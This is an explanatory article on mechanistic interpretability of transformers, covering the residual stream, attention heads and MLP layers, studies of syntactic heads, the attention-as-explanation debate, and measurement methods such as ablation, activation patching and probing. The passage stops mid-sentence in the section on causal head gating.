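# What attention heads, MLP layers and whole layers do in transformers

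## What are the parts of a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, and predicts what belongs in it or what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all current large language models follow it. Attention heads and MLP layers do most of the computing. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, often called feed-forward layers) process each position separately.

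Engineers choose how many attention heads and layers a model has, but training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a function to a head or an MLP layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, have to work out those functions after training. The conclusions they can draw depend a good deal on how the parts fit together.

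### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, which in this model is a list of 2,880 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (36 in this model), each with an attention layer (many heads side by side) followed by an MLP layer. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next token.

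Each component adds its output to the vector it found. Interpretability researchers call this running vector, one per position, the residual stream. Write $x_0$ for the embedding, $a_l$ for the output of the attention layer in layer $l$, and $m_l$ for the output of the MLP layer. After $L$ layers the vector is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this sum. Recent surveys still start from it, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

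Because $x_L$ is a sum, each logit splits into contributions from the individual components. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product $u_t \cdot x_L$, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. This equals $u_t \cdot x_0$, the embedding's contribution, plus one number, positive or negative, for each attention layer and each MLP layer. If the logit for "Paris" is 12, these contributions add up to exactly 12. If layers overwrote the vector instead of adding to it, no component would have its own term, and it would be much harder to work out what any single one does.

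Later terms depend on earlier ones, though. The fifth attention layer takes as input everything the first four layers wrote, so changing an early head also changes later terms. The dot product with $u_t$ measures only a component's direct effect on the logit, not its effect through other components.

Normalisation rescales vectors to keep training stable. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream after every addition, so in the 2017 transformer the stream is not strictly a plain sum. Most later models, including gpt-oss, normalise only the copy of the stream that each component reads. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains. They warn that this makes contributions along paths through different layers hard to compare.

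Components also share limited space in the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative, so a component's contribution may be to remove information from the stream.

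Some large models of 2026 have moved away from the equal-weight sum. DeepSeek (2026) gave its DeepSeek-V4 models several parallel streams, with the update

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $X_l$ holds all the streams, $A_l$ combines them into the single vector that layer $F_l$ reads, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes them with one another. A different scheme, Attention Residuals, comes from the team behind the Kimi models. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets it out, each layer's input is a softmax-weighted sum of the embedding and the earlier outputs, with weights that differ from layer to layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a cheaper version: outputs add up plainly within blocks of four transformer layers, and later layers weight the block totals.

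In both schemes a layer's input is still a sum of earlier outputs, but each output is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the text. Under Attention Residuals, the same head's output can count heavily for one later layer and hardly at all for the next. DeepSeek's scheme may depart less from the ordinary residual stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found near-identity mixing, which means that the streams stay largely separate from layer to layer, while layers read from and write to them selectively. This would resemble several ordinary residual streams side by side, whereas almost all the research on head functions up to 2025 concerns models with a single stream.

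### What an attention head computes

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. These are short vectors, with 64 numbers each both in the base model of 2017 and in gpt-oss. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may look at, and uses the results to average the values:

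$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the width of the stream. Vaswani and colleagues write the part before $W_O$ as $\operatorname{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. They divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to change it much.

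A case small enough to do by hand has two positions and value vectors of two numbers. Say that the query at position 2 scores 2 against the key at position 1 and 0 against its own key, after scaling. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, their total is 8.39, and the attention weights come out at 0.88 and 0.12. If the value at position 1 is (4, 0) and the value at position 2 is (0, 4), the head's mix is

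$$0.88 \times (4, 0) + 0.12 \times (0, 4) = (3.52,\ 0.48).$$

$W_O$ turns this pair into a full-width vector, which the layer adds to the stream at position 2. Equal scores would have made the mix (2, 2), while scores of 20 and 0 would have made it a nearly exact copy of the first value.

An attention layer runs many heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying the combined vector by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. The layer's output is therefore a sum over heads, $a_l = \sum_h h^{(h)}$, and the decomposition of the logit can include a separate term for each head.

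"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" groups the four matrices into two pairs. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ before scaling is $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$, and the head's output is $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which sets what the head moves from there. In the worked case, new OV weights would change the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) but not the attention weights 0.88 and 0.12, while new QK weights would change the attention weights but not the vectors.

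Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once to record every attention weight, then again with those weights frozen. Setting normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the softmax was the only non-linear step.

The split causes odd errors. One head in a small model may learn to attend from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely as the next word. This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the word the head is attending from, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that errors of this kind were common in one-layer models.

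Most current models take in word order through the QK circuit. The 2017 transformer added a position signal to the embedding, so the signal entered the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues note that modern models typically use rotary embeddings, which apply position to the queries and keys inside the head and don't add it to the residual stream.

### What an MLP layer computes

The MLP layer takes the stream vector at one position and applies

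$$\operatorname{MLP}(x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that works on each number separately. Vaswani and colleagues used the simplest choice, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of the middle vector is a neuron. Its row in $W_1$ determines which stream vectors activate it, and its column in $W_2$ is the vector it adds to the stream when active. Some researchers read such a pair as the key and the value of a memory.

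An MLP layer processes each position separately with the same weights, so any information it uses from elsewhere in the text must have come through an attention head. Holding the attention weights fixed makes a head linear, but an MLP layer stays non-linear because it applies a non-linear function in the middle of its calculation. Elhage and colleagues mostly analyzed models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

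### Where the parameters are

In the classic transformer design, two thirds of each layer's weights are in the MLP. The attention heads together are as wide as the residual stream. If the stream has width $d$, the query, key, value and output matrices each have $d^2$ parameters across all heads, for a total of $4d^2$ per layer. The MLP has $4d$ neurons, so its two matrices have $8d^2$ parameters in total.

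Current models have changed every term in this count. Sebastian Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated in April 2026), finds the overall structure still close to GPT-2's from 2019, but grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, has largely replaced the classic kind. In gpt-oss-120b, 64 query heads share 8 such sets, which cuts the attention weights to about 56% of what separate keys and values would need. Gated MLPs, now standard, add a third matrix that scales each neuron's activation. A gated layer with $m$ neurons has $3dm$ weights (*Mixture of Wide Experts*, 2026), so keeping the old total of $8d^2$ leaves room for only $8d/3$ neurons.

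Mixture-of-experts layers change the proportions most. They replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks 4 of 128 experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2.

| | Attention parameters | MLP parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder layer, 2017 base model ($d$ = 512) | 1.05 million | 2.10 million | 1 : 2 |
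| gpt-oss-120b, all weights | 0.96 billion | 114.71 billion | 1 : 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b, weights active for one token | 0.96 billion | about 3.6 billion | 1 : 3.7 |

These changes affect what counts as a part. When eight heads share keys and values, their circuits overlap, and deleting the key weights of one head damages the other seven. An "MLP layer" in a mixture-of-experts model contains many networks, most of them idle on any given token, so a statement about the layer's function may be true of only a few of its experts.

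### Encoders, decoders and models with both

The 2017 transformer has two stacks of six layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each position in it can attend to every other. The decoder writes the translation. Its mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no position can use words the model has yet to produce. Each decoder layer also has a third component, cross-attention, whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's output.

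Later models often kept only one stack. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder that fills in missing words. The GPT models and most other current language models are decoders.

Early studies of head functions used all three types of transformer, and results from one type do not necessarily apply to the others. For example, BERT can have a head that attends to the next word, which is impossible in GPT-2. Cross-attention heads in a translation model connect two texts, and a decoder-only model has no heads dedicated to this.

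### Three senses of "function"

Because the heads' outputs are added together, each head has its own term in the sum, but that term may not mean anything on its own. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls dividing a network into neurons, heads and layers the naive way to take it apart, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that these parts often don't correspond to meaningful roles. Even when they do, "function" can mean several different things.

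What a component does can mean three things. It can mean what the component responds to, such as the inputs that activate a neuron or the tokens a head attends to. It can mean how the component changes the logits or the input of later components. It can also mean what the model loses without the component, which researchers measure by ablation, replacing the component's output with zero or some neutral value.

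A neuron might activate on opening brackets and raise the logit of closing brackets. We could describe it as detecting opening brackets, based on what activates it, or as promoting closing brackets, based on its output. If a second neuron does the same thing, ablating the first may not worsen the model's performance, in which case the first has no function as measured by ablation.

Elhage and colleagues used all three senses. They showed how to multiply out the weights of a one-layer model to find which tokens excite a neuron and which logits it changes. Based on the OV circuits, they classed 10 of the 12 heads in one small model as copying heads, which tend to raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. This describes what the heads output, but not when they attend to a token or whether the model needs them. In a two-layer model, they ablated all the paths that run through the OV circuits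 of two heads in succession, and the model's predictions got only slightly worse. They said these paths might matter more in larger models, which have far more pairs of heads.

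## Do attention patterns show what a head does?

Researchers can read a head's attention weights directly from a running model, and the patterns they form on a text sometimes closely resemble grammatical relations. Much early work on head functions consisted of finding such patterns and naming heads after them. But the weights come from the QK circuit alone, so they don't show what information the head moves or whether the model uses it.

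### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 heads of BERT's base version. They treated each head as a classifier whose prediction for a given word is the other word that receives the most attention. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object.

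Position alone can predict some grammatical relations. A determiner's noun is often the next word, so a head that always attended to the next word would do fairly well on determiners without tracking grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
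|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The gap between the columns matters more than a head's accuracy alone. The best head for nouns that modify other nouns is right 70% of the time, but a rule that always picks the next word does equally well, so the score isn't evidence that the head responds to grammar. The direct-object head is almost 47 percentage points more accurate than its rule, a gap that a preference for certain positions can't explain.

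One head also did well at coreference, which means linking a mention such as "her" to an earlier mention of the same person. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a hand-written system with four matching rules.

No single head captured syntax as a whole (see the last row of the table). Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the weights of all the heads together, along with word embeddings. It attached 77% of words correctly. The grammatical information in BERT's attention is therefore spread over many heads.

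In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) found much the same result in larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. Their best BERT head for objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for a positional rule and 12.9% for the best head in a BERT with random weights. The random model's low score shows that the pattern comes from training and not from the architecture. They also tried to build a complete parse tree from each head's weights by choosing the tree with the highest total attention. Even when they supplied each sentence's true root, no head did much better than a trivial tree that branches to the right at every word.

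Htut and colleagues concluded that these models have some heads that each track a single syntactic relation, but none that parses whole sentences. Further training on grammaticality judgements barely changed this. They also warned that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax that such models are known to learn. Elena Voita and colleagues reported syntactic heads in a translation model the same year, so such heads are not unique to BERT.

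### Attention to the separator token

BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage. The token has no meaning of its own, but Clark and colleagues found that it received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If heads spread their attention evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token text would receive about 1/64.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to attend somewhere. In the direct-object head, for example, objects attend to their verbs while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the separator gathered a summary of the passage for other heads to read, heads at the separator's own position ought to attend broadly over the passage, but they put more than 90% of their attention on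 the separators themselves.

To test the idea, they calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention slightly has almost no effect on the error.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* how a head can attend strongly to a token that contributes almost nothing to its output. Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, which can be small even when the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is large, if the OV circuit produces a short vector $W_O W_V x_j$. They therefore measured the length of the whole product, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j \rVert$. For example, if a head gives two positions attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 4), the first position gets most of the attention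 but adds a vector of length only 0.088 to the weighted sum, while the second adds one of length 0.48.

In BERT, the more attention a head gave a separator token, the shorter the vector it took from that token tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the product of attention weight and vector length stayed small. This is good evidence that attending to separators is a no-op, because the product measures how much the head writes. Researchers later called tokens that draw attention in this way "attention sinks".

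The effect also appears with ordinary words. Vectors from common words were systematically shorter than those from rare words, while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency. BERT's OV circuits thus reduce the contribution of words like "the", which the attention patterns don't show. In a German–English translation model, vector lengths also matched source words to target words more cleanly than the weights did. However, a vector's length doesn't show whether any later component uses it.

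### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. If a classifier labels a film review negative and attends mostly to the word "waste", is "waste" the reason for the label? Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention does explain predictions, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

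Jain and Wallace tested mostly BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. Neither expectation held consistently. One measure of a word's importance is the gradient, which shows how much a small change in the input would change the output. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Randomly shuffling the attention weights often changed the output very little. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same, and usually found them. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01.

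One exception was a model that diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes. A few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction. Agreement with gradients also rose, to between 0.48 and 0.84, with a simple encoder that processed each word on its own. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was mixing information from the whole text into every position, so attention to the position of "was" might not mean attention to the word "was". They didn't test a transformer, but the same worry applies there because every attention layer moves information between positions.

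*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) describes a test that removes the most-attended position and compares the effect with that of removing a random one. The results tentatively supported using attention weights to judge which positions matter, but in many cases neither removal changed the classifier's decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding on correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, ignoring the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights give the same answer.

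Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On a news dataset, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so little could be learned about attention from that dataset. They then imposed the learned weights on a simpler model that processed each word without context. On the diabetes data, this model scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

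Their last experiment gave some support to both sides. They trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending as differently as possible, and these models classified about as well as the originals. But when they imposed such a model's attention weights on the simpler model, the score on film reviews fell to 0.700, below the 0.863 for equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should be cautious about relying on it.

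Jain and Wallace showed that a picture of attention weights doesn't establish which words a prediction depended on, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary. These results are compatible, and much of the disagreement was over what "explanation" should mean. The practical lesson for attention heads is to change the attention and see what happens, as researchers have since done.

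### Changing what heads attend to

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a direct test of this sort on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They gave the model incomplete sentences such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which fits the woman, and "dusty", which fits the window. They then forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "window".

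They scored the choice on a scale where 1 matches the model's behaviour on "The woman is" and 0 matches its behaviour on "The window is". The score averaged 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after it. If the model relied only on these heads to identify the subject, the score should have fallen below 0.5. The subject heads had a significantly larger effect than random sets of four other heads on the full distribution of next words, but not on the choice between the two test words. The experiment used only 48 sentences of one type, on a small model from 2019. Still, it tested the kind of head that earlier studies had named from attention patterns, and found that these heads had some influence on the model's predictions but did not control them.

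Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may carry the same information elsewhere, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives some support for the second idea. It reports that in BERT, heads attending to syntactic neighbours appear abruptly during training, just before the model's grammatical abilities do. Briefly suppressing this attention improved the final model, but suppressing it for too long damaged performance and kept the pattern from forming later.

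A head's apparent function can also depend on which sentences researchers use. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They studied two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 began attending to the adjective at about the time the model got better at telling the meanings apart.

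One of the two heads gave the adjective 76% of its attention on average. But when Rivière and Trott wrote "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mainly to "of", because it had been attending to the previous word. The other head still attended to "friendly", but neither head generalised when a verb or noun gave the clue instead of an adjective. The larger model had several heads that passed all these tests.

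Rivière and Trott then zeroed the query and key weights of the chosen heads, so that where a head attended no longer depended on the words. They measured how well the distances between the model's word vectors predicted human judgements of similar meaning. In the 14-million-parameter model, these distances could explain 15% of the variation in the judgements, and ablating the chosen heads lowered that figure by about 3 percentage points more than ablating control heads in the same way. In the larger model this difference was about 30 times smaller, and it disappeared in the final layer. So the heads with the most convincing attention patterns mattered least when ablated. One likely reason is that the larger model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the smaller one, and their functions may overlap.

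Which head does the job also depends on the random seed used in training. In nine more training runs of the small model that differed only in seed, the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

The broadest test so far comes from translation. To translate "it" into German, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) set the share of attention that a head gave to such a clue to 0.01 or 0.99, keeping its relative attention to the other words unchanged. Some heads attended strongly to relevant words, but altering them made no difference. Others normally gave the clue little attention, so a survey of attention patterns would have missed them,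 but forcing them to attend to it improved accuracy by up to 2 percentage points.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, extended the method to four language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and to 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity. Testing every head this way would have taken too long, so they used gradients to select the most promising 3% or so. They asked whether a head attends to a clue and whether the model needs it to, and also whether the model would do better if the head attended to the clue more.

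A head's attention pattern often doesn't match its effect on the model's output. One head in the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM attends strongly from the ambiguous word in the translation to the matching word in the source. When Maka and colleagues varied this attention from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy stayed within the margin of error. They suspect that other heads with similar attention compensate for the change. Certain other heads improved accuracy on several kinds of ambiguity, depending on which words the researchers made them attend to, so a label based on one relation between words would have been too narrow.

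Forcing 99% of a head's attention onto one word takes attention away from all the others, so accuracy may drop only because the head's attention to those other words was useful. Gains are easier to interpret, and training can make some of them last. Training one EuroLLM head to attend more to the noun a pronoun refers to raised accuracy from 83.1% to 85.8%, with almost no change in general translation quality.

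Researchers can also study a head through its effects, without looking at attention patterns. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses activation patching to search for heads that control sentence structure in multilingual models. This method copies a head's output from one run of the model into another. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, copying a single head's output was enough to push the model towards the other run's syntax. In mGPT, the effect was spread over more of the network.

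## How is a component's contribution measured?

Researchers measure what a head or an MLP layer contributes either by changing its output and running the model again, or by analysing the output as it is. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same head even when researchers apply them correctly.

### A case with two heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, each add 1 to a score that can't go above 1. The limit stands for anything that saturates, such as a probability. With both heads working, their contributions sum to 2, but the score is 1.

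| | Head A | Head B | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score lost on removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score regained on restoring, starting with both removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount added before the limit applies | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing head A doesn't change the score, because head B alone still brings it to 1. The same is true in reverse, so neither head is necessary. But each is sufficient, because if we remove both and restore one, the score returns to 1. The heads are redundant, which we only discover by removing them together. Direct attribution credits each head with what it adds, so each gets 1, and the total credit is 2 although the score is 1.

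Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this arrangement an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, in which both heads are needed for the score. In an AND gate, removing either head lowers the score by the whole point, while restoring only one doesn't raise it. Removing heads one at a time therefore finds both heads of an AND gate and neither of an OR gate, and restoring them one at a time does the reverse.

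Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a widely used set of criteria for faithful explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Here, removing A has no effect if B is present and an effect of 1 if B is absent, so A has no single importance to measure.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

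Zero ablation shows what a model loses without a head, but zero may be an unusual value for the head's output. If a head adds about 5 in some direction on every text, later layers have adapted to that constant during training, and removing it may hurt the model's performance even though the head carries almost no information about the text.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into an average and a deviation that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. But the average can also be unlike the head's real outputs. For example, a head that always adds either 1 or −1 can have an average near 0, which it never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's output on another text, though the result then depends on which text is used.

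Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. In *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

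Simple coding errors can matter much more. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The output matrix has mixed the heads by that stage, so the program deleted a small part of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the program's results correlated at only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

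Huang also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of the damage from ablation. GPT-2 small got 0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks.

### Activation patching

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, the copying of outputs between runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores each component's output. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but inserts one component's stored output from the clean run. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus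 the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If LD is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from −4 to −2 restores a quarter of the difference.

Denoising copies a component's clean output into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising copies its corrupted output into a clean run to test whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next MLP layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean output already includes the head's effect. Restoring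 the head alone fails, because the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace". The head would therefore show an effect under noising but not under denoising.

Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts name two political leaders and the answers are their countries, patching a component that makes country names in general more likely will have no effect. This selectivity can help show what a component does. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, studied how GPT-2 small completes number ranges such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Adding random noise to the input of one head cut the probability that the next token was a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they patched in the head's output for a different number, the probability was 88.0%. The head probably helps the model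 recognise that a number is there, whichever number it is.

Adding noise is also risky, because it can produce inputs unlike anything in training. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping names in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". With noise, one head of GPT-2 small appeared clearly harmful on two of their three metrics, although earlier work had found that it helps. The head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, and the noise largely destroyed this pattern.

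The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A probability close to zero can barely fall further, so measuring probability can miss heads that make the correct answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but a patch that breaks the model can also increase that difference by making the wrong answer less likely.

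### Path patching

When researchers patch a head, every later component that uses its output may change. Path patching limits the change to a chosen route, so researchers can tell whether an early head affects the answer only through a particular later head or also directly.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how to measure an early head's effect on the logits through a later head. The researchers first store the heads' outputs for an original and an altered prompt. They then rerun the original prompt with the early head's output taken from the altered one, holding all other heads at their original outputs but recomputing the MLP layers, and record the resulting input to the later head. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only that input with the recorded one, and measure the logits.

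Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended this to hypotheses about sets of paths. They fed an unrelated text into every path that should be unimportant under the hypothesis and checked how much the output changed. They used this to test a standard account of how heads in a two-layer model continue a repeated phrase. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the relevant heads do nothing and 100% is a perfect match on every example. Adding more paths raised the score to 73.5%, partly because one of the heads also tends to repeat earlier words in general.

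A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. In the two-head case, the hypothesis that only A matters would pass, and so would the hypothesis that only B matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a similar example with a majority vote, where any group of identical voters large enough to win explains the result perfectly.

### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

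Direct logit attribution calculates how much each component directly contributes to a logit, or to the difference between two logits. One run of the model is enough to cover all the heads and MLP layers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applied it to 50 small models that predict a property of elliptic curves, and found that the second MLP layer contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head.

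These direct terms can be far from a head's full effect. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compared the method with exact patching of all 1,600 heads in a model and found no correlation. Measuring only the direct path correctly credited two heads in the final layer, but gave a head in a middle layer 0.05 when its full effect was 0.27. An early head that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend could score zero.

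Direct attribution is narrower than patching, but it is sometimes the better measure. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used it to look for heads that resolve contradictions between the examples in a prompt. Patching clean outputs into the heads that detect a contradiction removes the contradiction, which makes those heads look as if they had resolved it. Direct attribution measures what each head adds while the contradiction is still there.

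The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the model, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that middle layers represent information the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and proposed learning a separate translation for each layer. So a nonsensical prediction from an early layer doesn't show that the layer lacks the answer.

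### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, from a component's output. If the probe succeeds, the output contains that information. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a simple probe may miss information that is there, a complex one may pick up accidental patterns, and neither shows whether the model uses the information. For example, if a head recorded perfectly whether a noun was plural but no later component read it, a probe would still succeed.

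A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a record with a website's name and IP address and asked for one of the two. They trained probes on the outputs of 20 heads per model to recognise this kind of retrieval. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but they also fired every time the same question was asked without the record, because they were reacting to the wording. Filtering the heads more strictly fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

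### Causal Head Gating

Nam and colleagues wanted to sort all the heads of a model at once by their effect on a task. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, where $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. With the model's own weights frozen, they train only the gates, to minimise

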